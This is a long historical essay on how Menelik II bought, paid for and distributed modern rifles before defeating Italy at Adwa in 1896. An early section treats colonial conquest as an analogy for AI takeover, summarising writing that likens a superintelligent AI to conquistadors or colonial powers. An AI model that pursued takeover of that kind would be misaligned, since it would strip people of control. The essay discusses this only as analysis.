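# Ethiopia's Victory at Adwa, the Spread of Modern Firearms to Resisters of Empire, and What It Suggests about AI

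## Ethiopia, Italy and the new rifles of the late nineteenth century

On 1 March 1896, in the mountains around Adwa in northern Ethiopia, the army of Emperor Menelik II destroyed an Italian colonial force. That October, Italy signed a peace treaty that recognised Ethiopia as a fully independent state. Most of Menelik's soldiers carried modern foreign-made rifles, some of which had come from Italy. The battle therefore raises the broader question of how fast a weaker party can obtain the strongest party's tools.

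### Conquest as an analogy for AI

Several writers on artificial intelligence use colonial conquest to explain what a gap in capability can do. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, examined three cases. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and took the Aztec capital two years later. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, and by 1513 Afonso de Albuquerque had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. Kokotajlo concluded that a small force with only somewhat better technology and cunning than its enemies can occasionally conquer a large part of the world, and that an AI takeover would not need godlike inventions either. He added that he was no historian and that case studies prove nothing about AI. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* (2026), an essay written with extensive AI help,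 adds the Scramble for Africa to the list and puts a superintelligent AI in the place of the European powers. OODA Loop's *A.I. Is Changing War. We Are Not Ready* begins with an 1893 battle in southern Africa, in which about 700 men fighting for the British South Africa Company repelled over 5,000 Ndebele warriors with the help of five Maxim guns, the first fully automatic weapons.

Other writers discuss a country that leads in AI, rather than an AI that conquers for itself. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, when the industrialising nations pulled away from everyone else, and describes a policy of American dominance. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) notes that Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and calculates that a similar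 rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. Forethought sees the spread of technology from the leader to other countries as one obstacle to such a rise.

Adwa is a counter-case because Menelik overcame that obstacle. He was resisting conquest by an industrial power, and he obtained the industrial powers' weapons in time to use them. African Arguments' *The Untold Story of the Battle of Adowa* (2026) concludes that "technology parity is a policy problem" and applies this lesson to African control of data and AI. The essay concerns sovereignty and does not discuss AI takeover, but it readily suggests a hopeful reply to the conquest analogy. If an empire without factories could rearm from its rivals' factories, perhaps those who trail in AI can catch up as well.

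Kokotajlo's own cases give some reason for caution. Afonso's enemies sometimes had more cannon than he did and still lost. Kokotajlo also doubted that 500 local warriors, given all of Cortés's equipment and expertly trained to use it, would have taken Mexico. If he is right, much depends on conversion, which means turning an acquired weapon into usable power through ammunition, skill, organisation and supply.

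### From the muzzle-loader to smokeless powder

In 1850 almost every infantryman in the world loaded his gun from the front. He stood up, poured powder down the barrel, rammed in a ball, fitted a percussion cap and fired, two or three times a minute. With a smoothbore musket he could rarely count on hitting a man beyond about 80 metres. Rifles, which have spiral grooves in the barrel that spin the bullet and keep it straight, had long been too slow to load for general use. The Minié bullet of 1849 solved this because it slid down the barrel easily, then expanded to grip the grooves when the powder went off. Rifles such as the British Enfield of 1853 had at least three times the range of a smoothbore, but they were no quicker to load.

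The breech-loader, a rifle loaded at the rear of the barrel, let soldiers fire faster. Prussia adopted one in 1841 and beat Austria with it in 1866, after which the other powers hurried to follow. A trained man could now fire eight to twelve shots a minute. He could also reload while lying down or crouching behind a rock, which was very difficult with a ramrod.

Most of the breech-loaders that followed used a metal cartridge holding bullet, powder and primer together, which made them reliable. A local craftsman could cast musket balls and mix gunpowder, but making drawn brass cases and primers required machinery, so anyone who bought the rifle had to keep buying cartridges or learn to make them.

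A repeater is a breech-loader that feeds several cartridges from a magazine. The Swiss adopted one in 1869, while the larger armies mostly waited until the 1880s. In 1886 France introduced the Lebel, the first army rifle to use smokeless powder. Black powder threw up a white cloud that gave away the firer's position and blocked his view. The new powder burned almost clean and drove a smaller bullet much faster. The bullet followed a flatter path, so a soldier who misjudged the distance was more likely to hit his target. The cartridges were also lighter, so he could carry more.

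| Weapon | Examples and year of adoption | Shots a minute | Rough range against one man / a massed body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothbore muzzle-loader | Standard until the 1850s | 2–3 | 80 m / 200 m |
| Rifled muzzle-loader | Enfield (Britain, 1853) | 2–3 | 300 m / 800 m |
| Single-shot breech-loader | Dreyse (Prussia, 1841), Snider (Britain, 1866), Martini-Henry (Britain, 1871), Gras (France, 1874) | 8–12 | 350 m / 1,000 m |
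| Black-powder repeater | Vetterli (Switzerland, 1869), Mauser 71/84 (Germany, 1884), Vetterli-Vitali (Italy, 1887) | 15–20 until the magazine is empty | 350 m / 1,000 m |
| Smokeless repeater | Lebel (France, 1886), Gewehr 88 (Germany, 1888), Carcano (Italy, 1891) | 15–20 until the magazine is empty | 500 m / 1,500 m or more |

These are round figures for a trained man on a firing range. Fear, smoke and poor training lowered all of them in battle.

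The smokeless repeater was the frontier capability of 1889, the best rifle that anyone had, and it was three years old. A ruler who bought French Gras rifles that year had a calendar lag of fifteen years, counting from when France first had them. Although his rifles were old, he had already made the largest single jump in the table, from two or three shots a minute to around ten. The gap between his rifles and the best available was much smaller than the gap between his rifles and a neighbour's muskets.

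### An old state with many armies

Ethiopia was a Christian empire that had survived invasions for centuries. *How Ethiopia avoided colonization in the late 19th century*, an essay from the newsletter An Africanist Perspective, attributes its independence to far more than one battle and goes back to the wars of 1529–1543 against the Adal Sultanate, which overran much of the country. The empire was also decentralized. It had no standing army, and the great regional lords, many of whom bore the title *ras*, raised their own troops and brought them to the emperor when he called, or to his rivals. For decades before 1855, the emperors had little power and the lords fought one another.

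Firearms had been in Ethiopia for several centuries without mattering much. According to *Firearms and Princely Power in Ethiopia in the Nineteenth Century* (Caulk 1972), cavalry dominated Ethiopian warfare until the second half of the nineteenth century, and Tewodros II, the warlord who made himself emperor in 1855, did not depend on guns for his rise. He still wanted them badly, and put European missionaries to work casting cannon.

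In 1862 Tewodros wrote to Queen Victoria and got no reply. He then imprisoned the British consul and other Europeans, and in 1868 a force of about 13,000 British and Indian soldiers marched inland to his mountain fortress at Magdala to free them. On 10 April, on the plain of Arogee below the fortress, Tewodros's men charged into the fire of the new Snider breech-loading rifles. About 700 of them died, while the British had about twenty wounded, two of whom later died. Three days later the British stormed the fortress and Tewodros shot himself. The British then left Ethiopia, since they had come only to free the prisoners.

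Menelik knew Magdala because he had been Tewodros's captive there as a boy. According to an essay in African Arguments, he escaped in July 1865 and was already king of Shewa, the central province his family had ruled, when the British hauled their guns up the mountain in 1868. The essay also says he watched them do it, which cannot be right, but he almost certainly heard about it.

Kasa of Tigray, another lord, gained more directly. He had let the British pass through his lands in the north, and they left him cannon, muskets and ammunition. In 1871 he beat a larger army with these weapons, and the next year he took the crown as Yohannes IV. When Egypt invaded in 1875 and 1876, he defeated it both times and captured thousands of Remington breech-loaders. Menelik submitted to him in 1878 but kept Shewa, and continued to expand southward and acquire weapons.

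Caulk argues that by the last quarter of the century nobody could contend for national leadership without firearms, especially breech-loading rifles. He notes that rival Ethiopian armies grew to over 100,000 men each, with several tens of thousands of muskets and breech-loaders. The change was recent and uneven. Oromo traditions from the west recall that in the mid-1880s their mounted spearmen could still more or less hold their own against Menelik's forces. Cattle plague and famine after 1888 hastened the decline of cavalry. The lords also acquired the new weapons, and no European-style army under central command emerged. In Caulk's view, the spread of rifles and even machine-guns reinforced the old fragmentation of power. This makes the victory of 1896 somewhat puzzling, since it required those same lords to fight on one side.

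### A treaty in two languages

Italian troops landed at the Red Sea port of Massawa in February 1885. Britain had encouraged them because it wanted to keep the French out without paying for the port itself. The Italians pushed inland, and in January 1887 Ras Alula, who commanded Yohannes's northern frontier, surrounded an Italian column of about 500 men at Dogali. When the column ran out of ammunition, his men charged and killed 430 of the Italians.

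Yohannes died in March 1889 of a wound from a battle with the Mahdists of Sudan, and Menelik proclaimed himself emperor within weeks. Italy had courted Menelik for years as a counterweight to Yohannes. On 2 May 1889, at his camp at Wuchale (Uccialli in Italian, Wichale in some histories), Menelik signed a treaty with the Italian envoy, Count Pietro Antonelli. Italy recognised him as emperor and promised him money and weapons. In return he accepted Italian rule over the coast and part of the northern highlands, which became the colony of Eritrea.

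The Italian and Amharic versions of Article 17 of the *Treaty of Wuchale* differed. Rubenson (1964) translated both in *The Protectorate Paragraph of the Wichalē Treaty*. In the Italian, the emperor "consents to avail himself" of the Italian government for all his dealings with other powers. In the Amharic, "it shall be possible for him to communicate" with the kings of Europe through Italy's good offices. The Italian version creates an obligation and comes close to handing over his foreign policy, while the Amharic only lets him send messages through Italy if he wishes. Neither version could override the other, because Article 19 made both official, with equal force.

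The General Act of Berlin of 1885 required a European state to announce any new protectorate on the African coast, so in October 1889 the Italian prime minister, Francesco Crispi, notified the other powers of Article 17. Most of them accepted the claim, but Russia and the Ottoman Empire did not. Menelik did not know that Italy claimed a protectorate over his country, and in December he wrote directly to Queen Victoria, the German emperor and the French president. He learned of the claim in the summer of 1890 from the British reply, which told him that copies of the correspondence would go to the king of Italy, and from a similar reply from Berlin.

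Rubenson presents strong evidence against the long-standing claims by Italian writers that Menelik's interpreter, Yosef, was to blame or that Menelik knew what he had signed. A treaty of 1883 between Italy and Shewa had already given Menelik the option of having Italian officials forward his letters. The Amharic text of 1889 repeats that formula, changing only "you" to "he", while the Italian text departs from it. Antonelli, who drafted the Italian text, knew Amharic. He later recounted that Menelik had asked him at Mekelle whether going through Italy was a matter of friendship or obligation, and that he had answered friendship. Count Augusto Salimbeni, the Italian envoy who had to deal with the consequences, wrote privately in October 1890 that he now understood how to get such splendid results, by putting what Italy wants in the Italian text and what Menelik wants in the Amharic, and leaving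 the mess to whoever comes later.

Giglio (1965) argued in *Article 17 of the Treaty of Uccialli* that Rome had wanted precedence over other nations, not a protectorate, and that Antonelli had agreed with Menelik on an option but carelessly left the old Italian draft unchanged, trusting to the spoken understanding. On this view, Crispi created the dispute when he notified the powers against Antonelli's advice. Rubenson replied in *Professor Giglio, Antonelli and Article XVII of the Treaty of Wichalē* that the Italian wording amounted in substance to a protectorate and that its author could hardly have missed this. The two historians disagree about which Italian was responsible, but they agree on the point that matters for the causes of the war, which is that Menelik had refused an obligation and the Amharic text imposed none.

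### From the treaty to the war

Menelik protested to King Umberto of Italy in August 1890. Antonelli returned that winter to try to save the article, but failed. The empress, Taytu Betul, told him directly that Ethiopia would never accept protection. The two sides also quarrelled over land. A supplementary convention of October 1889 based the frontier on "actual possession". The Italians had occupied the highland town of Asmara in August 1889, so they could use the phrase to claim more land than Menelik thought he had given away.

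In February 1893 Menelik informed the European powers that he was renouncing the treaty. African Arguments holds that he deliberately waited years to act, until his rifles and ammunition were ready. This is probably true to a large extent, although famine afflicted the country until about 1892 and would have given any ruler reason to wait. Italians judged the delay more harshly. Vico Mantegazza, who published a book on the war in 1896, complained that Menelik had taken the crown, the arms and the money and then abandoned the friends who supplied them.

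Crispi wanted an empire in the Horn of Africa, and his government expected better weapons and tactics to make up for small numbers. It also expected the Ethiopian lords to divide. Cortés had won in Mexico by exploiting such divisions, and most of the warriors in his final assault were local allies. The same expectation seemed reasonable in Ethiopia because Ras Mengesha of Tigray, Yohannes's son, had lost the throne to Menelik and had worked with the Italians for a time. But in June 1894 Mengesha went to Addis Ababa carrying a large stone, a customary sign of submission, and set it down before Menelik.

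The fighting began that December, when Bahta Hagos, a chief in Eritrea, rebelled against the Italians and died in the revolt. General Oreste Baratieri, the commander in the colony, suspected that Mengesha was about to invade. He defeated Mengesha at Coatit and Senafe in January 1895 and occupied Adigrat in March and Adwa in April. He also proclaimed the annexation of Tigray, where his garrisons were now deep inside the Ethiopian empire.

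On 17 September 1895 Menelik called the country to arms. Lords from every region answered, including some whom Italy had counted on and others whose lands Menelik had recently conquered. The army that marched north numbered over 100,000. On 7 December its advance guard under Ras Makonnen, the governor of Harar, reached the mountain of Amba Alagi, which Major Pietro Toselli was holding for Italy with about 2,000 askari, African soldiers in a European colonial army. Makonnen's men overran the position and killed Toselli and most of his force.

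## How Menelik bought, paid for and distributed his weapons

Ras Makonnen, who won the battle of Amba Alagi, was also one of Ethiopia's main gun buyers. Since 1887 he had governed Harar, a trading city in the eastern highlands where caravans from the coast stopped on their way inland. Many of the rifles his men carried up Amba Alagi had probably passed through Harar.

### The road from the sea

Menelik's home kingdom of Shewa lay several hundred kilometres from the coast, and he never held a port. Earlier rulers had faced the same difficulty. Murray and Pankhurst (1993), in *Class and Trade*, argue that for more than a thousand years power in Ethiopia moved back and forth between inland rulers, who were close to the gold, ivory and slaves that foreign merchants wanted, and rulers nearer the sea, who could stop imports on their way inland. When guns began to arrive in the 1520s, Harar kept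 them, and in 1527 rebelled against the Christian empire.

Menelik ran into this problem in 1876, when he gave a French trader named Arnoux a caravan of 165 camels carrying goods for Europe. The caravan carried 2,100 kilograms of ivory, 6,900 of coffee, nearly 2,000 hides and 1,300 kilograms of civet, a musky secretion used in perfume. Arnoux valued the goods at about 200,000 francs. Egypt controlled the coast, and its governor at Zeila, Abu Bakr, confiscated everything and locked Arnoux up for three months. Darkwah (1966), in *The Rise of the Kingdom of Shoa*, has little doubt that Menelik looked for ports outside Egyptian control because he feared this would happen again. He encouraged the French to open Obock and the Italians to open Assab. From about 1879 he sent at least one caravan a year to the sea.

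Egypt withdrew from Harar in 1885 and left the city to a local emir, whom Menelik defeated in January 1887. Menelik now held the inland end of the best road to the Gulf of Aden. Soon afterwards the French moved their main settlement from Obock to Djibouti, which gave him a friendly port where the road met the coast.

The journey between the coast and Shewa was slow and dangerous. Traders had to hire camels, buy food and water for men and animals, and cross country controlled by Afar or Somali chiefs. A royal official, Azaj Walde Tsadek, organised the king's caravans from Ankober in eastern Shewa. He could draw on the royal stores and had a much easier time than private merchants, who sometimes waited for months on the coast.

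### Ivory and civet for Gras rifles

The career of Sarkis Terzian, an Armenian from Arapgir in the Ottoman Empire, shows how the arms trade worked in the 1890s. *Habeşistan İmparatoru II. Menelik’in Silah Taciri* (Çakar 2020) reconstructs his career largely from Ottoman archives. Terzian came to Harar in 1882, at about fourteen, to work for an uncle who had settled there when Egypt ruled the city. After Menelik took Harar, Terzian entered his service, and Menelik later made him governor of two districts. These posts gave him control over hunting there, and he sold the animal products in Europe.

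In 1892 Terzian took 1,600 kilograms of ivory and 300 kilograms of civet to Europe and sold them in Paris and London. (Çakar calls the civet fur, but it was probably the perfume ingredient.) He owed Menelik part of the proceeds in weapons. That same year he bought Gras rifles worth 80,000 francs from Belgian factories and delivered them to Menelik. France was replacing the Gras with the Lebel, so used ones were easy to find. Çakar does not give the number of rifles, but 80,000 francs would have bought 4,000 at 20 francs each or 2,000 at 40 francs, so the deal supplied enough for a few thousand men at most.

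The route is known in some detail because Ottoman diplomats followed Terzian in the autumn of 1893, fearing that he was arming Armenian revolutionaries in Anatolia. The embassy in Brussels reported that he had bought rifles in Liège, the centre of Belgian gunmaking, and had sent some of them to Marseille. His agent there was Mirza Banç, an Armenian who imported cloth from the Levant. A ship of the Messageries Maritimes, a line that the French state subsidised, then took a consignment down the Red Sea to the French colony on the Gulf of Aden. The Ottomans relaxed once the French confirmed that the guns were going to Ethiopia.

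The consignments the diplomats traced were small. One in September 1893 weighed 330 kilograms, or about eighty rifles at four kilograms each. Another in October consisted of 180 Remingtons, 100 revolvers and about 1,000 cartridges. A good part of Menelik's arsenal must have arrived in lots of this size.

Camels carried the rifles from the French coast up to Harar. Makonnen forwarded weapons to Menelik and also bought some for himself. In January 1896, with the war already under way, the *Pall Mall Gazette* reported that Terzian was in Manchester selling ivory for Makonnen and buying guns with the money. Makonnen also used the British port of Zeila, and once got permission from London to bring in 100 Winchester rifles and 20,000 cartridges through it. Many rifles ended up in the royal arsenal, which equipped the emperor's guard directly. Others went to provincial governors, who might lend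 a rifle to a peasant soldier for one campaign and take it back at the end.

By 1892 Menelik had been importing guns for over a decade, and men other than Terzian had sold him most of them. So Çakar is probably too generous in crediting Terzian with supplying a large part of the weapons that the Ethiopians used at Adwa, as was the Washington newspaper that called him the Bismarck of Abyssinia in 1905.

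### The other suppliers

The most famous of these men was the French poet Arthur Rimbaud, who had given up writing and become a trader in Aden and Harar. In 1885 he went into partnership with Pierre Labatut, a French arms dealer who already knew Menelik. In a letter home that December, Rimbaud described their goods as old percussion muskets that armies had discarded forty years earlier. Dealers in Liège or France sold them for 7 or 8 francs each, and Menelik paid about 40. The enormous cost of the journey came out of the difference. Labatut died before they left, so Rimbaud took the caravan up alone. He reached Shewa in February 1887, where Menelik beat down the price and charged him for Labatut's debts. Rimbaud then had to go to Makonnen in Harar to collect his money.

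Rimbaud's prices help show what other dealers were selling. In February 1883 an informant in Marseille told the British that Jules Brémond, another Frenchman, had shipped arms worth 36,000 francs. Brémond said he had 6,000 rifles, and that Menelik had already advanced him about 80,000 francs for them. If the informant's valuation and Brémond's count are both right, the guns cost six francs each and can hardly have been breech-loaders.

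In February 1886 Menelik gave Léon Chefneux a caravan to exchange for firearms. No figures survive for Chefneux's deliveries, but Darkwah thinks they must have been as large as those of Brémond or Labatut. Alfred Ilg, a Swiss engineer who had come to Shewa in the late 1870s, built for Menelik, advised him on Europe and helped him deal with the traders, including Rimbaud. In 1894 Menelik gave Ilg the concession for a railway to Djibouti, which Ilg pursued with Chefneux, but the railway came too late to carry any rifles to Adwa.

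Italy was probably the largest single supplier. Count Antonelli first sold Menelik 2,000 Remingtons under a private contract and delivered them in 1882, seven years before the Treaty of Wuchale. He is thought to have signed a second contract for 50,000 more, but it is unclear how many of these arrived. Menelik paid for nearly all of the later Italian shipments, mostly in ivory, although Italian officials called them gifts. When Antonelli left Shewa in December 1885, he arranged for a caravan to take 966 tusks to Assab as part of what Menelik owed.

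The table lists the main dated consignments. The figures up to 1889 come from Darkwah and the last two from Çakar. Many are counts made at Aden or on the Somali coast, so some of the guns may never have reached Menelik.

| Date | Supplier | Firearms | Ammunition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1876–79 | Italian expedition and envoys | 447 rifles, shotguns, pistols and cannon | 12,000 cartridges |
| 1882 | Antonelli | 2,000 Remingtons | Unknown |
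| 1882 | Paul Soleillet (French) | 200 breech-loaders, 2,000 muskets | Unknown |
| 1883 | Brémond | 6,000 "rifles", probably old muzzle-loaders | Unknown |
| Feb 1885 | Captain Pino (French) | 2,197 rifles | 292,000 percussion caps, 41,200 cartridges |
| June 1885 | Savouré (French) | 3,000 muskets, 24 other guns | 600,000 percussion caps, 33,000 cartridges |
| Jan–Feb 1886 | Labatut | 2,588 guns | 80,000 percussion caps, 198,000 cartridges |
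| 1886–87 | Rimbaud | 800 rifles, perhaps from Labatut's stock | Unknown |
| 1887 | Soleillet's stock, sent after his death | 2,100 rifles | 300,000 Remington cartridges |
| 1887 | Captured at Harar | Krupp cannon and an unknown number of rifles | 600,000 to 2 million cartridges |
| Jan 1889 | Antonelli | 4,700 Remingtons, 268 presentation guns | About 222,000 cartridges |
| Early 1889 | Brémond | 2,500 Remingtons | Unknown |
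| 1892 | Terzian | Gras rifles worth 80,000 francs | Unknown |
| Oct 1893 | Terzian | 180 Remingtons, 100 revolvers | 1,000 cartridges |

Muzzle-loaders made up a large part of the early deliveries. The hundreds of thousands of percussion caps also show this, since Remington and Gras rifles did not use them. Menelik bought what he could get, and better guns gradually replaced the old ones.

### How many rifles did he have?

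Historians and popular writers give very different totals, partly because some count every firearm and others count only breech-loaders. Some also count just the weapons Menelik owned as king of Shewa, while others count those that all the lords of Ethiopia brought to the war.

One common estimate is that Menelik had about 25,000 modern rifles by 1887, but that number is easier to believe as a total that includes muskets. The consignments that Darkwah describes as rifles add up to only about 13,000 by the end of that year, and nearly half of these are Brémond's six-franc guns. Chefneux's unrecorded deliveries, Antonelli's second contract and the rifles captured at Harar could account for some of the difference.

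Darkwah gives two totals for 1889. He counts 21,726 rifles and 11,692 other guns in the documented imports, or about 33,400 in all, but elsewhere he says that Menelik had at least 60,000 guns of all kinds. He regards the documented imports as only part of the whole, which is reasonable given how many shipments have no figures. Antonelli estimated in October 1888 that at least 50,000 of Menelik's men had European firearms, which supports a total closer to 60,000.

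Italy's own count suggests that popular accounts exaggerate when they link the Treaty of Wuchale to a delivery of 30,000 rifles and 28 cannon. In February 1896, three weeks before Adwa, Italian officials listed the arms that Italy had helped Menelik to acquire. According to Caulk, they counted just over 14,000 muzzle-loaders, about as many Remingtons, 5,800 Vetterli rifles and carbines, some millions of cartridges, and the occasional machine-gun and field piece. The firearms total about 34,000 for the whole period. Antonelli and other Italians had delivered nearly 7,000 of the Remingtons before the treaty, which leaves at most about 13,000 breech-loaders for the treaty and the years after it. The figure of 30,000 may be the total for all Italian supplies, muskets included. However, the officials worked from very incomplete records, so they may have missed a large shipment.

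The highest estimate is 100,000 guns by 1896, which is plausible if it counts all firearms in the empire, but less so if it counts only breech-loaders. Menelik's 60,000 guns in 1889 were those of Shewa alone, and the northern lords who had served Yohannes added tens of thousands more, including Remingtons captured from Egypt. Imports continued until the war, though some of the oldest muskets must have fallen out of use. Çakar puts the number of Ethiopians with rifles at Adwa at 80,000, which fits a total of 100,000 if some weapons stayed behind with garrisons.

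Some totals are wrong. Çakar writes that Yohannes bought French Gras rifles for 24 million thalers. (The Maria Theresa thaler, an Austrian silver coin, was the main money around the Red Sea.) That sum is about 120 times Menelik's entire yearly tribute in the late 1880s, which was perhaps 200,000 thalers.

It is unclear whether Menelik's Russian rifles arrived before the battle. Russia favoured Menelik, and an Ethiopian mission visited St Petersburg in the summer of 1895. Some accounts credit Nikolai Leontiev, a Russian adventurer who travelled with the mission, with bringing Menelik 30,000 Berdan rifles, the Russian army's single-shot breech-loader, but they usually name no ship or landing date. If Russia promised the rifles during that visit, they had about eight months to reach the mountains of Tigray before the battle. Other weapons were still on their way after it. In August 1896 an Italian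 cruiser seized the Dutch steamer *Doelwijk*, which was carrying arms to Djibouti for Menelik. It is safer to assume that most of the Berdans arrived after Adwa and to leave them out of any estimate of the army that fought there.

A mixture of Egyptian and French sources is the more likely origin of Menelik's roughly forty artillery pieces at Adwa, though some writers also call these Russian. Yohannes had captured cannon from Egypt in 1875 and 1876. The Egyptians also left German-made Krupp guns at Harar, and Menelik acquired them with the city. Witnesses disagree about whether there were two or four of these and whether he took them home, but Darkwah counts six cannon in his possession by 1889. The light quick-firing Hotchkiss guns that the Italians faced in 1896 were a French make and probably came through Djibouti.

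### Paying for rifles by conquest

Shewa itself produced little that Europeans wanted. As Murray and Pankhurst point out, Ethiopia's exports had long come mostly from outside the Christian highlands. Gold came from the rivers of the west, civet from the Muslim kingdoms of the south-west, and ivory, coffee and slaves largely from the south. Menelik could obtain these goods by trade, but he could get them more cheaply by conquering the places they came from.

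Most of the peoples to the south and west of Shewa were Oromo, whom older books call Galla. Menelik's ancestors had been conquering them since the eighteenth century with very few guns. Darkwah stresses that firearms could not have been decisive until about 1880. Before then the Shewans won because they attacked by surprise with much larger numbers and because the Oromo groups were hostile to one another. Rifles mattered more as the frontier reached better organised peoples.

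The clearest case is the Arsi, an Oromo people south-east of Shewa. They were fairly united and could field more men than Menelik. His armies attacked them four times between January 1881 and December 1883, lost heavily and achieved very little. The fifth campaign began in May 1886 and lasted through the rains. In one attack the Arsi killed over 700 Shewans, but on 6 September Menelik's army killed 6,000 or more Arsi in a single battle. Darkwah attributes the Arsi's final defeat to the invaders' superior weapons. Menelik conquered Harar four months later.

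The king took two-thirds of the booty from each conquest, which was mostly cattle and captives. Conquered provinces then paid him yearly tribute in ivory, civet, gold and cash. His subjects could not trade in gold, ivory or firearms, and he could buy any goods in the markets before anyone else. Merchants paid him a tenth of the value of their goods to enter Shewa and another tenth to sell them there. Europeans estimated his cash tribute at about 70,000 thalers in 1886, and Harar owed another 30,000 a year after its fall. Darkwah puts the total tribute, including goods, at no less than 200,000 thalers a year.

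A thaler was worth a little over four francs in the 1880s, so this tribute was worth more than 800,000 francs. At Rimbaud's price of 40 francs each, it would have bought about 20,000 old muskets. Menelik had many other expenses, including the gold he owed Yohannes as tribute until 1889, but dealers were willing to cross the desert for sums like this. The rifles he bought went to the armies that conquered the next province, which then had to pay tribute as well.

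Conquest also supplied Menelik with soldiers. By the 1880s his royal troops were almost all war captives and new recruits. Most of the men in the provincial garrisons were Oromo.

The slave trade also brought in money, though less directly. The law forbade Christians to sell slaves, and Muslim merchants ran the trade. Between 2,000 and 4,000 slaves a year reached the coast directly from Shewa. The king took one thaler for each slave who entered the kingdom and another if a merchant sold the slave there. This came to a few thousand thalers a year, far less than the tribute. But the caravans that brought slaves also brought ivory and coffee, and Menelik believed the merchants would come less often if he stopped them from selling slaves. He proclaimed the slave trade illegal but did not enforce the ban. Darkwah calls the proclamation largely propaganda, meant to help Menelik obtain firearms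 from Europeans.

### What the conquered peoples paid

Shewan armies burned villages and carried off or destroyed whatever they found. In 1878 a force sent to suppress a revolt among the Soddo Oromo came back with 6,000 or 7,000 cattle and 3,000 to 4,000 captives. The Arsi later told a French missionary that they had lost 12,000 people in the battle of September 1886, twice the figure in Menelik's chronicle.

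Darkwah suggests that the wars may have killed at least a quarter of the original population of the conquered provinces. He bases this on the number of campaigns, two or three in most years, and on the deaths reported in a few of them. His estimate is only an informed guess, because nobody had counted these populations and it covers conquests over several generations. But Darkwah is generally sympathetic to Menelik, and he found deaths on this scale believable.

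Those who stayed on the land became *gabbar*, tenants who owed labour and produce to a Shewan governor and his soldiers. In the 1880s at least 50,000 soldiers garrisoned the provinces, and they lived largely on what the *gabbar* grew. They occupied fortified towns on high ground, from which they could watch the countryside. Some captives did return home. In 1878 Menelik wrote to the European powers that he had freed 5,000 on one occasion and 20,000 on another, although he had an obvious interest in saying so.

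Darkwah argues at one point that the conquests helped to limit the slave trade by bringing order to the regions where raiders had operated. Elsewhere he says that as many slaves reached the coast after the conquests as before, and possibly more. The second statement deserves more weight because it rests on travellers' estimates from both periods.

Menelik continued his wars in the south after Italy became a threat. In 1894, a year after he renounced the Treaty of Wuchale, he led an army against the kingdom of Welayta. J. G. Vanderheym, a French visitor, described the killing in a book published in 1896. At Adwa, Menelik was therefore defending the independence of an expanding empire, and people he had recently conquered had paid for many of his army's rifles.

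### Did a cartridge factory free Ethiopia from its suppliers?

Menelik's breech-loaders made him dependent on whoever sold him cartridges. Darkwah's totals for 1889 include about 1,970,000 cartridges for 21,726 rifles, or about ninety per rifle. At ten shots a minute, a soldier would use up ninety cartridges in nine minutes.

Suppliers understood that this gave them power. In 1888 Vincenzo Ragazzi, an Italian doctor and envoy, asked his government for 80,000 cartridges for Menelik. The Ministry of War refused because Menelik had declined to attack Yohannes, and it preferred to wait until his intentions were clearer.

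Menelik did open a cartridge factory, but it played a smaller part in this than some popular accounts claim. Caulk, citing Count Salimbeni's diary, says only that Menelik opened the factory and built a new powder mill. These did not amount to an arms industry, but they were useful. For example, a small workshop can refill used brass cases with powder and a new bullet, which is much easier than making the cases.

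Menelik's later purchases also show that he still depended on imports. In 1903 Terzian contracted with a British firm for a million cartridges, and 780,000 had landed at Djibouti by early September. Newspapers reported that summer that Terzian was proposing to set up a cartridge factory in Ethiopia. Menelik gave him a concession for one in 1905 and Terzian bought machinery in Europe, but a British company took over the concession in January 1906. If Menelik could already have made all his own cartridges, he would have had no reason to import a million or negotiate for another factory.

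At Adwa, the Ethiopians depended mainly on foreign cartridges, and above all on those they had stockpiled. Menelik's long wait before going to war let him accumulate ammunition while several suppliers were still competing to sell it, so a supplier who refused him during the war could do much less damage.

### Who received the rifles

In Shewa the guns went to the king's own men first. Murray and Pankhurst describe how Menelik's grandfather, Sahle Selassie, owned some 500 matchlocks in the early 1840s, issued them only to guards on duty and collected them every night. Menelik had far more guns but also gave them to his own men first. By 1887 he had at least 19,000 royal troops, including a bodyguard of 9,000 to 12,000 men who received the newest weapons. He fed them from the royal kitchens when they were on duty and gave them monthly pay in salt bars and grain, and a yearly clothing allowance.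 When he sent a general on a difficult campaign, he often lent him some of these men.

Early on, Menelik also recruited soldiers from northern Ethiopia, where guns were more common and men knew how to use them. He told Arnoux in 1875 that with 10,000 such men he could become master of all Ethiopia. As more Shewans learned to shoot, he needed the northerners less. He tried to keep firearms away from the peoples on his borders, and European travellers needed his permission to take even their own guns into his outer provinces.

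Darkwah concludes that firearms strengthened the crown. The king of Shewa appointed his governors, could dismiss them at will and took back their wealth when they died, so even a well-armed governor depended on him. Caulk argues that rifles reinforced the fragmentation of power in Ethiopia as a whole. The two arguments are largely compatible, because Darkwah writes about Shewa, a kingdom with a single source of guns, and ends his history in 1889. When Menelik became emperor, he acquired vassals in the north who had their own armies, captured Remingtons and, in some cases, their own contacts on the coast.

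Menelik never took these weapons away. He could hardly have done so before Adwa, because he needed the lords and every rifle they could bring. The wide distribution of guns helped in the war against Italy, since the army could assemble with most of its weapons already in its hands. But a discontented lord could also use the same rifles to resist the emperor.

Caulk links the spread of firearms to later armed challenges to the government by regional lords. By 1907 Menelik had allowed one of the great lords, apparently Ras Mikael of Wollo, to replace his cavalry with perhaps 20,000 infantry carrying firearms. In 1909, when Menelik was gravely ill, the governor of southern Tigray raised more than 9,000 men with rifles and machine-guns to keep out a general from Shewa. The rebels nearly won, but they stopped to loot and used up most of their ammunition before government reinforcements arrived.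 In 1916 Mikael marched on Addis Ababa with his own field guns, and the government stopped him only when fresh troops attacked his army from behind.

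## Why the arms embargo on Africa did not stop the trade to Ethiopia

On 2 July 1890, at a conference in Brussels, seventeen states agreed to keep modern firearms out of most of Africa. Italy, France, Britain, Russia and Belgium signed. Menelik went on buying rifles until the war with Italy began more than five years later, and much of what he bought came from these countries or passed through ports they controlled.

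### Old rifles in search of buyers

Between 1886 and 1891 France, Germany, Britain, Italy and Russia all adopted new rifles, which left each of them with a huge stock of breech-loaders that still worked. Armies kept some for their reservists and sold others to dealers. The other great powers were getting rid of their own, so the dealers looked for customers to whom a single-shot breech-loader was still a great improvement. The embargo therefore began just as Europe had more second-hand breech-loaders to sell than ever before.

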